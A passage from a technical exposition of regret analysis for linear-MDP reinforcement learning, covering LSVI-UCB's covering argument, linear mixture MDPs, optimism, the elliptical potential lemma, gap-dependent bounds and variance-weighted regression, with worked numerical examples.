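Take d = H = 10, λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000 past episodes. For a single fixed V and the same constants (noise of scale H and a determinant of at most $(1+n)^d$), the noise sum is at most

$$10\sqrt{10\log(10{,}001)+2\log100}\approx101.$$

For the uniform bound, ε = dH/n = 0.01 and L ≈ 6,325. The value of B has to come from repeated substitution. Starting from B = 100, the formula gives a noise bound of 972, and the bias of 32 raises the required β to 1,004. Putting B = 1,004 back in gives β = 1,095, the next round gives 1,098, and after that the value stays put. At B = 1,098 the bracket consists of these terms:

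| Source | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant of the Gram matrix | $\frac d2\log(1+n)$ | 46 |
| Cover of w | $d\log(1+4L/\varepsilon)$ | 147 |
| Cover of the bonus matrix | $d^2\log(1+8\sqrt d\,B^2/\varepsilon^2)$ | 2,644 |
| Failure probability | $\log(1/\delta)$ | 5 |

The sum is 2,842, and the bonus matrix accounts for 93% of it. The noise sum is therefore at most $\sqrt{400\times2{,}842+8}\approx1{,}066$, more than ten times the bound for a fixed V. With the cruder discretisation term of the published lemma, the bound would be about 1,100. The cover used here may have as many as $10^{1{,}212}$ members. A union bound over so many members is still useful because the deviation it must allow for grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

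With β = 1,098, the bound on the model error falls below the trivial value H = 10 only for state-action pairs whose effective sample count exceeds about 12,000. The noise part alone requires a count above 11,000. In a linear MDP, the effective count after 10,000 episodes is at most n + λd = 10,010, so the bound does not improve on the trivial one for any pair.

With this β, the bonus at every state-action pair is at least 1,098/√10,010 ≈ 10.97 throughout the first 10,000 episodes, which is enough to push the estimate up to the cap of 10. LSVI-UCB therefore assigns the value 10 to every pair at every step of those episodes, so all actions are tied in every state.

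Much of this comes from loose constants. Keeping V between 0 and H halves the noise scale. A symmetric 10 × 10 matrix has 55 free entries, not 100. The triangle inequality gives a tighter bound here than the inequality with the two factors of 2. The Gram determinant also has the smaller bound $(1+n/(\lambda d))^d$. With these changes and ε = 0.1, the noise bound drops to about 267 and β to about 300, so the model-error bound becomes informative at about 900 effective samples.

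With the same constants, a fixed V gives β ≈ 76 and requires about 58 effective samples. In this example, covering the class therefore multiplies the radius by about 4 and the number of effective samples required by about 16. The factor of 4 is close to √d ≈ 3.2, and adjusting the constants cannot remove the √d.

### Linear mixture MDPs and value-targeted regression

Another linear model avoids the cover altogether. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, study linear mixture MDPs, in which the transition distribution is a combination of d known base models with unknown weights:

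$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j\,P_j(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

In the van example of a linear MDP, the learner knows the probability of blocked roads at each state-action pair but not where the van goes when the roads are blocked. In a mixture model, it knows both distributions of the van's next position and has to learn θ, the pair of probabilities that is the same for all states and actions.

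Averaging a value function over the next state gives

$$(PV)(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j\,(P_jV)(s,a)=\langle\phi_V(s,a),\theta\rangle,\qquad\phi_V(s,a)=\big((P_1V)(s,a),\dots,(P_dV)(s,a)\big).$$

This is again linear, but in a mixture model the features depend on V and the unknown coefficients do not, which is the reverse of a linear MDP. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2024) and much other work on mixture models start from this identity.

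The learner can therefore pool targets that come from different value functions. Value-targeted regression uses the value function of the episode in which the transition occurred and never changes the target afterwards. At one step of the horizon it solves

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{\tau=1}^{n}\Big(\langle\phi_{V^\tau}(s_\tau,a_\tau),\theta\rangle-V^\tau(s'_\tau)\Big)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

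where $V^\tau$ is the learner's value function for the next step in episode τ. The learner computes $V^\tau$ before episode τ begins, from earlier episodes only. When the environment draws $s'_\tau$, the function is already fixed, so $V^\tau(s'_\tau)-(PV^\tau)(s_\tau,a_\tau)$ has mean zero given the past. The self-normalised inequality applies directly, with no union bound over value functions.

The passage to a new V then costs nothing. Let Σ be the Gram matrix of the features $\phi_{V^\tau}(s_\tau,a_\tau)$. The inequality bounds $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_\Sigma$ by a radius β of order $H\sqrt d$ up to logarithms (for base models that are probability distributions and θ of bounded length), and by Cauchy–Schwarz

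$$\big|\langle\phi_V(s,a),\hat\theta-\theta\rangle\big|\le\beta\,\|\phi_V(s,a)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\quad\text{for every }V.$$

In the mixture model, the function V may depend on the data in any way, because the analysis only has to bound the error in one vector of d numbers, and V enters only through the known features. In a linear MDP, the corresponding unknown is the whole matrix $\mu_h$, with one row per state. Ayoub and colleagues obtain regret of order $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ in the mixture model, a factor of √d smaller than the regret of LSVI-UCB. Their theorem for general model families contains a covering number for the set of transition models, and for mixtures its logarithm is of order d.

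UCRL-VTR, the original algorithm for linear mixture MDPs, assumes the same transition model at all H steps and fits one model to all the data. It keeps the set of models that predict past value targets nearly as well as the best fit, and plans with the one that gives the highest value. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a version with a separate matrix and regression vector for each step. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) covers both the episodic and the discounted infinite-horizon settings.

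The regression learns only the parts of θ that affect the predicted values. If some V has the same average under both of the van's base models, its targets contain no information about θ, but the prediction for that V is also the same however θ divides between the two models. Ayoub and colleagues demonstrated this in a small environment called WideTree. The agent's first choice determines its reward, and its second only determines which of many equally good final states it reaches. UCRL-VTR quickly learned a good policy there, although its model of the transitions remained poor. An optimistic algorithm that predicted next states was slower because it kept exploring the irrelevant second choice.

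The authors designed WideTree to favour their method, so the result illustrates the mechanism more than it measures the typical gain. RiverSwim, a standard problem in which the agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward, is a fairer test. With 3 to 5 states, 100,000 episodes were barely enough for the rival algorithms to learn a good policy, and UCRL-VTR had the lowest regret. A version that kept the value targets but explored by taking occasional random actions, rather than optimistically, had much higher regret in RiverSwim.

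This approach requires extra computation and prior knowledge. To compute $\phi_V(s,a)$, the learner has to average V under each of the d base models. With a million possible next states and d = 10, that takes up to ten million multiplications per state-action pair. Computing V at each next state also requires maximizing over actions, and the estimate for each action requires the same averages one step later. By contrast, LSVI-UCB evaluates V only at the next states it has stored, at most 10,000 of them after 10,000 episodes.

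Lin and colleagues call the missing component an "integral oracle" and regard it as impractical. Their algorithms avoid it in the bilinear special case, $P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top M\psi(s')$, where the features $\phi$ of the current state-action pair and $\psi$ of the next state are known and the matrix $M$ is unknown. Ayoub and colleagues suggest planning by Monte Carlo simulation in the same case, and say that optimistic planning is intractable for general model families.

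The bounds for mixture MDPs have a smaller power of d, but this does not mean less data in every problem, because neither model contains the other at a comparable dimension. A mixture MDP with d = 1 has one known base model, whose transition matrix can have any rank up to the number of states, so a linear MDP may need very many features to represent it. Conversely, a linear MDP with the single feature φ = 1 and an unknown distribution over a million states needs about a million base models as a mixture. Tabular problems fit both models, with d = SA in the linear MDP and d = S²A in the mixture model. For 100 states and 5 actions, these dimensions are 500 and 50,000.

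### The same cover in later work

Papers from 2026 still use the cover from LSVI-UCB, with small extensions for new objectives. The argument adapts easily because it needs only a class that does not depend on the data and a value function that changes little when its parameters change little.

*Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies a learner with a separately parameterized policy. The learner's value function is the average of Q under that policy, not the maximum over actions. Taking a maximum does not enlarge the cover, but the average depends on the policy, so the policies must be covered too. With $d_x$ policy parameters, the logarithm of the covering number has the usual terms of order d and d² plus a third of order $d_x$. If $d_x$ is much smaller than d², the d² term from the bonus matrix is still the largest.

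In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), several agents learn at once and the value function includes an adjustment for risk. This adjustment is Lipschitz, meaning that the value changes by at most a constant times the change in Q, so a cover of the Q-functions also gives a cover of the value functions. The proof must again cover every bonus matrix that could arise, because the actual matrix depends on the learner's trajectory.

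*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) studies rewards that an adversary may change between episodes. Its algorithm runs least-squares value iteration for three different tasks, each with its own class of value functions. The proof restates the concentration lemma of Jin and colleagues for any class fixed in advance, then counts the parameters of each class. The bound on individual parameters grows with KH, but the effect is again only logarithmic.

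Lin and colleagues face the hardest case for the cover. Their algorithm turns an objective based on visit frequencies into rewards that depend on the estimated transition model. That model stores one row per observed next state, so its number of parameters grows with the sample, and a bound based on counting them would grow too. The proof instead compares the estimated rewards and value functions with those that the true transition model would produce, and adjusts the size of the bonus to the data collected. The resulting bound depends on neither the number of states nor the number of stored transitions.

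## From model error to a regret bound

The covering argument supplies a radius β, of order dH up to logarithms, for which the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. At every state, action, step and episode,

$$\big|\phi(s,a)^\top w_h^k-\big(r_h+P_hV_{h+1}^k\big)(s,a)\big|\le\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{(\Lambda_h^k)^{-1}}.$$

In proofs in this field, the event that the model-error bound holds is called the good event. The bound limits the error of one backup, while regret adds up losses over H steps and K episodes.

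The simple bound of Hε on the error in the values requires a model error of at most ε everywhere. An exploring learner can't rely on this, because some directions of the feature space may have almost no data even after a million episodes. The regret proof requires the errors to be small only at the state-action pairs that the learner visits.

### Optimism

Suppose H = 1 and there are two actions. The learner estimates the first at 6 with a bonus of 2, and the second at 7 with a bonus of 0.5. The upper estimates are 8 and 7.5, so the learner picks the first action. On the good event, no action is worth more than 8, and the chosen one is worth at least 6 − 2 = 4. The learner therefore loses at most 4, which is twice the bonus of the action it chose, and the accuracy of the other estimate doesn't enter the bound.

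With more than one step, the argument needs the upper estimates to be valid at every step. On the good event, LSVI-UCB satisfies

$$Q_h^k(s,a)\ge Q_h^\star(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s,a,h,k.$$

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step both value functions are 0. Now suppose $V_{h+1}^k\ge V_{h+1}^\star$ at every state. Then

$$\phi(s,a)^\top w_h^k+\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{(\Lambda_h^k)^{-1}}\;\ge\;r_h(s,a)+(P_hV_{h+1}^k)(s,a)\;\ge\;r_h(s,a)+(P_hV_{h+1}^\star)(s,a)=Q_h^\star(s,a).$$

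The first inequality holds on the good event. The second holds because $P_h$ takes an average, and averaging a larger function gives a larger result. Capping the left-hand side at $H$ preserves the inequality, since $Q_h^\star$ never exceeds $H$. Taking the maximum over actions gives $V_h^k\ge V_h^\star$, which completes the inductive step.

The order of these steps explains why the bonus has to be so large. Agarwal and colleagues prove the same property for UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm for tabular MDPs, with a much smaller bonus. They first use $\hat P V_{h+1}^k\ge\hat P V_{h+1}^\star$, which leaves only the error $(\hat P-P)V_{h+1}^\star$. The optimal value function does not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds this error without a union bound over functions. Their first step requires $\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ to be a probability distribution. The ridge estimate need not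 be one, as in the van example, so a larger $V$ can produce a smaller $\hat PV$. The proof for linear MDPs therefore has to compare the two value functions under the true $P$, which leaves an error involving the learner's own $V_{h+1}^k$.

Optimism holds at every state at once, so an adversary may choose the starting state of each episode.

### The recursion along one episode

Because the value estimates are optimistic, the loss in episode $k$ is at most $V_1^k(s_1^k)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)$, the gap between the estimated and true values of the learner's policy $\pi_k$. This bound does not involve the unknown optimal policy.

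Write $\Gamma_h^k=V_h^k(s_h^k)-V_h^{\pi_k}(s_h^k)$ for this gap at step h, and $u_h^k$ for the elliptical width of the visited pair $(s_h^k,a_h^k)$, computed from the data of earlier episodes. The learner's upper estimate exceeds the true backup of $V_{h+1}^k$ by at most the bonus plus the regression error, which together are at most $2\beta u_h^k$. Jamieson, in *Linear MDPs and Online RL*, calls this excess the surplus. Subtracting the Bellman equation for $\pi_k$ gives

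$$\Gamma_h^k\le\big(P_h(V_{h+1}^k-V_{h+1}^{\pi_k})\big)(s_h^k,a_h^k)+2\beta u_h^k=\Gamma_{h+1}^k+\nu_h^k+2\beta u_h^k.$$

Here $\nu_h^k$ is the average of $V_{h+1}^k-V_{h+1}^{\pi_k}$ over the possible next states minus its value at the state that actually came up. Applying the inequality H times and summing over episodes yields

$$\text{Regret}(K)\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nu_h^k+2\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}u_h^k.$$

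The terms $\nu_h^k$ form a martingale difference sequence, and this time no covering argument is needed, because the learner computes $V^k$ and $\pi_k$ before episode k begins, so neither depends on that episode's transitions. Each term lies in an interval of length 2H, so by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the martingale version of Hoeffding's, their sum is at most $H\sqrt{2T\log(1/\delta)}$ with probability at least 1 − δ. The sum of bonuses will be much larger.

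### Why the errors add up instead of multiplying

In the recursion, the gap at step h + 1 enters the gap at step h with a coefficient of 1. Any larger constant would compound over the episode. Jin and colleagues remark that a naive adaptation of linear bandit algorithms gives regret exponential in H. They do not derive this, but one such adaptation is easy to write down.

One analysis treats each step as its own linear regression for $Q_h^\star$, with errors in the next step's values as arbitrary disturbances of the regression targets. The estimate at a pair (s,a) is a weighted sum of the targets with weights $\alpha_i(s,a)$. If each target is off by up to ε, the estimate can be off by as much as $\varepsilon\sum_i|\alpha_i(s,a)|$. For the van at (0, 1), the weights sum to 1.24 on the mostly blocked days and −0.29 on the mostly clear days, so the error can grow by a factor of 1.53 per step,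 or about 70 over ten such steps. In d dimensions, the general bound on the per-step factor is √n times the width. This bound is about √d even when the data cover all directions as evenly as possible. For d = H = 10, the resulting guarantee is worse by a factor of $\sqrt{10}^{\,10}=100{,}000$.

In a linear MDP, the disturbance in each regression target is a linear function of the features plus noise. Let $E=V_{h+1}^k-V_{h+1}^\star$ be the error in the next step's values. The target from transition i is off by $E(s'_i)$, whose average given the pair $(s_i,a_i)$ is $(P_hE)(s_i,a_i)$. This average is linear in the features because $P_h$ maps every function to a linear one. The regression therefore returns $(P_hE)(s,a)$ at any new pair $(s,a)$, up to a ridge bias that β already covers. Since $(P_hE)(s,a)$ is an average of E under a true probability distribution, it cannot exceed the largest value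 of E. The rest of the disturbance, $E(s'_i)$ minus its average, is noise, which β also covers.

### The elliptical potential lemma

What remains is the sum of the widths. Each visit adds data in the direction of its feature vector, so a d-dimensional space cannot keep supplying large widths. The elliptical potential lemma makes this precise. For any sequence of feature vectors of length at most 1, and λ ≥ 1,

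$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_h^k)^2\le2\log\frac{\det\Lambda_h^{K+1}}{\det(\lambda I)}\le2d\log\Big(1+\frac{K}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

The proof takes three lines. Every eigenvalue of $\Lambda_h^k$ is at least λ ≥ 1, so the squared width lies between 0 and 1, and there $x\le2\log(1+x)$. Each visit multiplies the determinant of the Gram matrix by $1+(u_h^k)^2$, so

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\big(1+(u_h^k)^2\big)=\log\frac{\det\Lambda_h^{K+1}}{\det(\lambda I)}.$$

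The upper bound on the determinant from the self-normalised bound then gives the second inequality. The lemma is deterministic and holds however the learner chooses its actions.

With d = 10, λ = 1 and K = 10,000, each squared width could be as large as 1, but the lemma bounds their sum by 138. With one-hot features and equal numbers of visits to all ten state-action pairs, the sum is about 75, so the lemma is loose by less than a factor of 2. In a linear MDP, the effective sample count after n episodes is at most n + λd, so the squared widths sum to at least log(1 + K/(λd)), or 6.9 here, even if the learner visits the same pair every time.

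The regret involves the widths themselves and not their squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_h^k\le\sqrt{K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_h^k)^2}\le\sqrt{2dK\log\Big(1+\frac{K}{\lambda d}\Big)},$$

which is about 1,180 in the example, against about 620 for the even one-hot visits.

### The regret theorem

Summing over the H steps and adding the martingale term gives, with λ = 1 and up to constants in the logarithm,

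$$\text{Regret}(K)\le H\sqrt{2T\log\frac1\delta}+2\beta H\sqrt{2dK\log\Big(1+\frac Kd\Big)}.$$

With β of order dH, the second term is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, which equals $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ because T = KH. This is the regret bound of Jin and colleagues, which is $O(\sqrt{d^3H^3T\iota^2})$ with logarithmic factors included, where $\iota=\log(2dT/\delta)$. One factor of √ι comes from β and the other from the potential lemma. The martingale term is smaller by a factor of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt H$. To bound expected regret, Agarwal and colleagues add δKH in case the good event fails, and set δ = 1/(KH) so that this term equals 1.

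Each power of d and H has its own source:

| Step of the proof | Factor it contributes |
|---|---|
| Range of the value function, in β | H |
| Self-normalised inequality for one fixed V, in β | √d |
| Union bound over value functions with a bonus matrix, in β | √d |
| Sum of the widths at one step | √(dK) |
| Sum over the steps of an episode | H |
| Product | $d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$ |

When H = 1 there is no next value function, so the union bound is unnecessary. The regret is then of order d√K, the known rate for linear bandits.

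### From regret to sample complexity

A regret bound also limits how many episodes it takes to find a good policy. If every episode starts in the same state, the learner can pick a number k between 1 and K uniformly at random, run the algorithm up to that episode and keep the policy $\pi_k$. The expected loss of this policy is Regret(K)/K, and by Markov's inequality its actual loss is at most three times that with probability at least 2/3. The learner picks k at random because the theorem bounds only the average loss over the K episodes, so the last policy could be bad.

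Setting $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}/K=\varepsilon$ gives

$$K\approx\frac{d^3H^4}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes},\qquad T=KH\approx\frac{d^3H^5}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{steps}.$$

Jin and colleagues state $d^3H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples, each a factor of $H$ fewer than their regret bound implies. Their episode count appears to be a slip, because substituting it into the bound gives an average loss of $\sqrt{H}\,\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The correct number of episodes is $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

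### The bound in numbers

The theorem is only informative once it beats the trivial bound KH, which holds for any behaviour at all. For d = H = 10, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the published constants put this point very far out. The radius grows slowly with K, and at five billion episodes the noise bound of Jin and colleagues is about 1,550. Their two regularisation terms add 126, so β ≈ 1,680. Inserting this into the regret bound, with the published factor log(1 + K) in the potential lemma, shows that it falls below KH at

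$$K\approx5\times10^9\ \text{episodes}.$$

The surpluses of an episode, $2\beta u$ at each of H steps, must add up to less than H, so a typical width u must be below 1/(2β). That requires an effective sample count of about 4β², or 11 million, at the pairs the learner visits. The potential lemma only guarantees a harmonic average count of K/(2d log(1 + K)), which is K/447 here, so K must be about 447 times 11 million, or five billion.

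With the same constants, the average loss needs about 7 × 10¹¹ episodes to fall to 1, a tenth of its largest possible value. The order-of-magnitude formula $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ gives 10⁷, and the whole difference comes from the constants and logarithms it omits.

The break-even point depends strongly on the constants in β. The tighter version of the covering argument, which gave β ≈ 300 at 10,000 episodes, lowers the break-even point to about 1.8 × 10⁸ episodes, where the radius is about 365. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* analyses LSVI-UCB with the much larger choice $\beta=78\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dT/\delta)}$, which makes β about 49,000 and raises the break-even point to about 5.6 × 10¹² episodes.

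So the theorem shows how regret scales, but it is no use for predicting the regret of a run of realistic length. It is also a poor guide to setting β, because people who run these algorithms choose much smaller bonuses. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) simulates LSVI-UCB with β = Hd, with no constant or logarithm. For a competing algorithm, Cert-LSVI-UCB, it multiplies the theoretical form of the radius by 0.0004. With bonuses that small, the proof of optimism no longer applies, and whether the estimates stay above the optimal values has to be checked empirically.

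### Comparison with tabular bounds

One-hot features give d = SA, so we can compare the result directly with those for tabular algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues prove two bounds for UCB-VI, a simpler one of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ and a refined one of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}+H^3S^2A$, whose second term grows with K only through logarithms. The table uses S = 100, A = 5 and H = 10, and ignores constants and logarithms.

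| Bound | Order | Size relative to the refined tabular bound, for large K | Episodes until it falls below KH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB with one-hot features | $H^2\sqrt{S^3A^3K}$ | 500 | 1.25 × 10¹⁰ |
| UCB-VI, simple | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | 10 | 5 × 10⁶ |
| UCB-VI, refined | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}+H^3S^2A$ | 1 | 5.5 × 10⁶ |

The linear bound is larger than the simple tabular bound by a factor of A√S and larger than the refined tabular bound by a factor of SA. The refined bound is useful only in long runs, because its constant term alone exceeds the trivial regret bound KH for the first five million episodes.

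Apart from a logarithmic factor, the whole gap comes from the radius, which is of order HSA for LSVI-UCB, H√S for the simple analysis and H for the refined one. For tables, Agarwal and colleagues bound the sum of $1/\sqrt{N}$ over all visits, where N is the visit count of the state-action pair, by $2H\sqrt{SAK}$. With d = SA, the potential lemma gives the same order up to the logarithm.

Part of this excess comes from covering the bonus matrix. Covering all functions on the S states directly instead lowers the radius to order $H\sqrt{SA}$ and the regret to order $H^2SA\sqrt K$, only a factor of $\sqrt A$ above the simple tabular bound. The remaining $\sqrt A$ comes from the self-normalised inequality, which holds for all directions of the d-dimensional feature space at once, whereas the tabular analysis needs a bound only along the d coordinate axes.

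Linear features are still useful where they fit. With a million states, 5 actions and d = 10, the simple tabular bound has a factor $S\sqrt A$ of about 2.2 million, while the corresponding factor in the linear bound is $d^{3/2}\approx32$.

### Logarithmic regret when actions differ by a minimum gap

The √K rate comes from problems in which near-optimal actions are hard to tell apart. If every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by a clear margin, the learner eventually stops making mistakes. Define

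$$\mathrm{gap}_h(s,a)=V_h^\star(s)-Q_h^\star(s,a),\qquad\mathrm{gap}_{\min}=\text{the smallest nonzero value of } \mathrm{gap}_h(s,a).$$

If $\mathrm{gap}_{\min}>0$, the regret of LSVI-UCB is of order

$$\frac{d^3H^5}{\mathrm{gap}_{\min}}\log T$$

up to lower-order logarithms, as *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* proves. The algorithm is the same as before and needs no knowledge of the gap. Only the analysis changes.

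It begins by writing the expected loss of an episode as the expected sum of the gaps of the actions taken. The task is then to count how often the learner can make a mistake of a given size. Fix a step h and let N be the number of episodes in which the value lost from step h onwards is at least Δ. By optimism, the learner's overestimates in those N episodes add up to at least ΔN. By the recursion and the potential lemma, they add up to at most about $2\beta H\sqrt{2dN\log(1+N)}$. Comparing the two gives

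$$\Delta N\lesssim2\beta H\sqrt{2dN\log(1+N)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N\lesssim\frac{8d\beta^2H^2\log(1+N)}{\Delta^2},$$

which is of order $d^3H^4/\Delta^2$ up to logarithms. The left-hand side grows like N and the right-hand side like √N, so N cannot keep growing with K at a polynomial rate.

This step applies the potential lemma only to a selected set of episodes. This is valid because the Gram matrix built from all past data is at least as large as one built only from the selected episodes. The actual widths are therefore no larger than those computed from the selected episodes alone, which the lemma bounds.

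We group the mistakes by gap size, with the first group running from $\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$ to $2\,\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$ and each later group covering gaps twice as large, up to H. Mistakes with gaps between Δ and 2Δ contribute at most about $2\Delta\cdot d^3H^4/\Delta^2=2d^3H^4/\Delta$ to the regret. This bound halves from one group to the next, so the smallest gaps dominate, and the total per step is of order $d^3H^4/\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$. Summing over the H steps gives the last factor of H, and the log T comes from β².

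For the linear mixture model, the same method gives UCRL-VTR a regret of order $d^2H^5\log^3(T)/\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$. This is a factor of d smaller than the bound for linear MDPs, again because the analysis doesn't have to cover the value functions. For $\mathrm{gap}_{\min}\le1/(3dH)$ and H ≥ 3, every algorithm has expected regret of order at least $dH/\mathrm{gap}_{\min}$ on some linear MDP. The upper bound for linear MDPs is larger than this lower bound by a factor of $d^2H^4$, ignoring logarithms, which is a million for d = H = 10.

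Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap-dependent bound improves on $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ only when K exceeds $d^3H^6/\mathrm{gap}_{\min}^2$. With d = H = 10 and a gap of 0.1, that is 10¹¹ episodes. The condition $\mathrm{gap}_{\min}>0$ is also restrictive in the problems where linear features are most useful. If the state space is continuous, Q* varies continuously, and the best action changes from one region to another, the gap between the two actions shrinks to zero at the boundary, so no positive minimum exists and the theorem does not apply.

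The 2026 simulations compare LSVI-UCB, Cert-LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++, which weights each transition by its estimated variance, on random linear MDPs of four sizes, with ten instances of each. The regret of LSVI-UCB++ divided by log(K + 1) is nearly flat towards the end of the runs, which fits logarithmic growth over that range. Its regret late in the runs is also lower when the minimum gap is larger, across gaps from 0.2 to 0.8, as the theory predicts. LSVI-UCB++ had lower regret than the other two throughout, but all three use bonuses set by hand, so the comparison reflects the tuning as well as the algorithms.

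## Variance weighting and the optimal dependence on dimension

LSVI-UCB has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret of smaller order than $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, and their construction also works for linear MDPs. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$, which is 10 when $d = H = 10$. Since regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, an algorithm with 10 times the regret needs 100 times as many episodes to reach the same average loss. Later algorithms close the gap by using the variance of the next state's value where LSVI-UCB uses its range.

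### The lower bound

*VOQL* (Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, 2022) describes the hard instance as H independent linear bandits embedded in one MDP, where the learner has to solve a constant fraction of the bandits. In outline, the agent starts in a chain of states that give no reward. At step h it picks a vector a of d signs. With probability $1/H+\langle m_h,a\rangle$ it moves to a state that gives reward 1 at every remaining step, and otherwise it moves one state along the chain. Each step has its own unknown vector $m_h$, whose entries are +Δ or −Δ. The features are the signs plus two extra coordinates, suitably scaled.

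To choose well at step h, the learner has to find the d signs of $m_h$. One sign changes the probability of the jump by 2Δ, and a single jump has a variance of about 1/H. After K episodes the learner can detect a change of about $1/\sqrt{HK}$. If Δ is of this size, the learner still gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong. Each wrong sign costs 2Δ of jump probability, and a jump in the first half of the episode is worth about H. The loss per step is therefore of order dΔH, and over H steps and K episodes it adds up to

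$$d\,\Delta\,H^2K=d\sqrt{H^3K}.$$

The agent reaches most steps of the chain because it jumps out with probability about 1/H at each step, and so stays to the end with probability about 1/e. The probabilities are valid when dΔ is below 1/H, so K must be at least about d²H.

The lower bound of order dH√(HK) comes from a chain of H linear bandits in which a success has probability about 1/H and is worth a reward of about H. The agent then faces on the order of H bandits per episode. A single linear bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 has a lower bound of order d√K, so H bandits with rewards scaled up by H would give dH²√K if the noise scaled up equally. No MDP can achieve this, because the total reward in an episode is at most H. Making successes rare reduces the noise, which lowers the regret from each bandit by a factor of √H. Two simpler constructions give only dH√K. In the first, the agent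 plays H separate bandits one after the other, with rewards between 0 and 1. In the second, a success is worth H but has probability 1/2, so the agent leaves the chain after about two steps and faces only two bandits per episode.

In this instance, the value of the next state has a variance of about $H^2\cdot(1/H)=H$ at each step. Its range is still $H$, so a learner that assumes the largest variance possible for that range uses a variance of order $H^2$, which is too large by a factor of $H$. The square root of this factor is the $\sqrt{H}$ in the gap.

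### Weighting each transition by its variance

Suppose two independent observations of the same quantity have standard deviations 1 and 5. Their plain average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}/2\approx2.5$, which is worse than the first observation alone. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its variance reduces the standard deviation to 0.98.

Weighted ridge regression applies the same idea to transitions. Let $\bar\sigma_i^2$ be an upper estimate of the variance of the next value in observation i. At one step of the horizon, with n past transitions, the learner computes

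$$\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar\sigma_i^{-2}\phi_i\phi_i^\top,\qquad \hat w=\Sigma^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar\sigma_i^{-2}\phi_iV(s'_i).$$

Σ is a weighted Gram matrix, in which a transition with variance 4 counts a quarter as much as one with variance 1. Dividing each feature vector and target by $\bar\sigma_i$ and then running ordinary ridge regression gives the same estimate. If the $\bar\sigma_i$ are valid, the rescaled noise has variance at most 1. The formula is for known rewards. If the rewards are unknown, the learner can add the observed reward to each target, as VOQL does.

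Using this requires a concentration bound that depends on the variance of the noise. For noise with variance at most σ² and magnitude at most R, the Bernstein-type inequality of Zhou and colleagues bounds the self-normalised sum by order $\sigma\sqrt d+R$ up to logarithms, compared with $R\sqrt d$ from the sub-Gaussian bound. In a linear bandit with n rounds, this lowers the regret bound from order $Rd\sqrt n$ to $R\sqrt{dn}+d\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}$. With d = 10, R = 10 and a standard deviation of 1, that is about $42\sqrt n$ instead of $100\sqrt n$.

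The leftover R still matters in an MDP. UCRL-VTR⁺, the algorithm that Zhou and colleagues built on this inequality for linear mixture MDPs, has regret of order $\sqrt{d^2H^2T+dH^3T}$, which matches the lower bound only if d is at least H. A sharper inequality, from later work by Zhou and Gu, replaces R with the largest product of a noise term and the width of its feature vector at the time, with the width capped at 1. A large noise term then matters only in a direction with little data, and an algorithm can limit its effect by giving observations in such directions less weight. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this sharper inequality.

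The gain of √H comes from the law of total variance. For a fixed policy π and deterministic rewards, the total reward of an episode differs from its expectation by

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1})-(P_hV_{h+1}^\pi)(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

Each term has mean zero given the past, so the expected sum of the one-step variances equals the variance of the total reward. A total between 0 and H has variance at most H²/4. With H = 10, the ten one-step variances therefore sum to at most 25 in expectation, although a single one can be as large as 25. Using only the range to bound each variance gives 25 per step, or 250 in total.

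In the regret bound, write each width as $\bar\sigma$ times the width of the rescaled feature vector. Cauchy–Schwarz and the elliptical potential lemma then give

$$\beta\sum_{k,h}\|\phi_h^k\|_{(\Sigma_h^k)^{-1}}\lesssim\beta\,\sqrt{\sum_{k,h}(\bar\sigma_h^k)^2}\;\sqrt{dH},$$

up to logarithms and lower-order terms. The sum of the variances is of order H²K. If the radius β is of order √d, the product is $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, the lower bound.

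| Factor in the regret | LSVI-UCB | With weights and radius √d |
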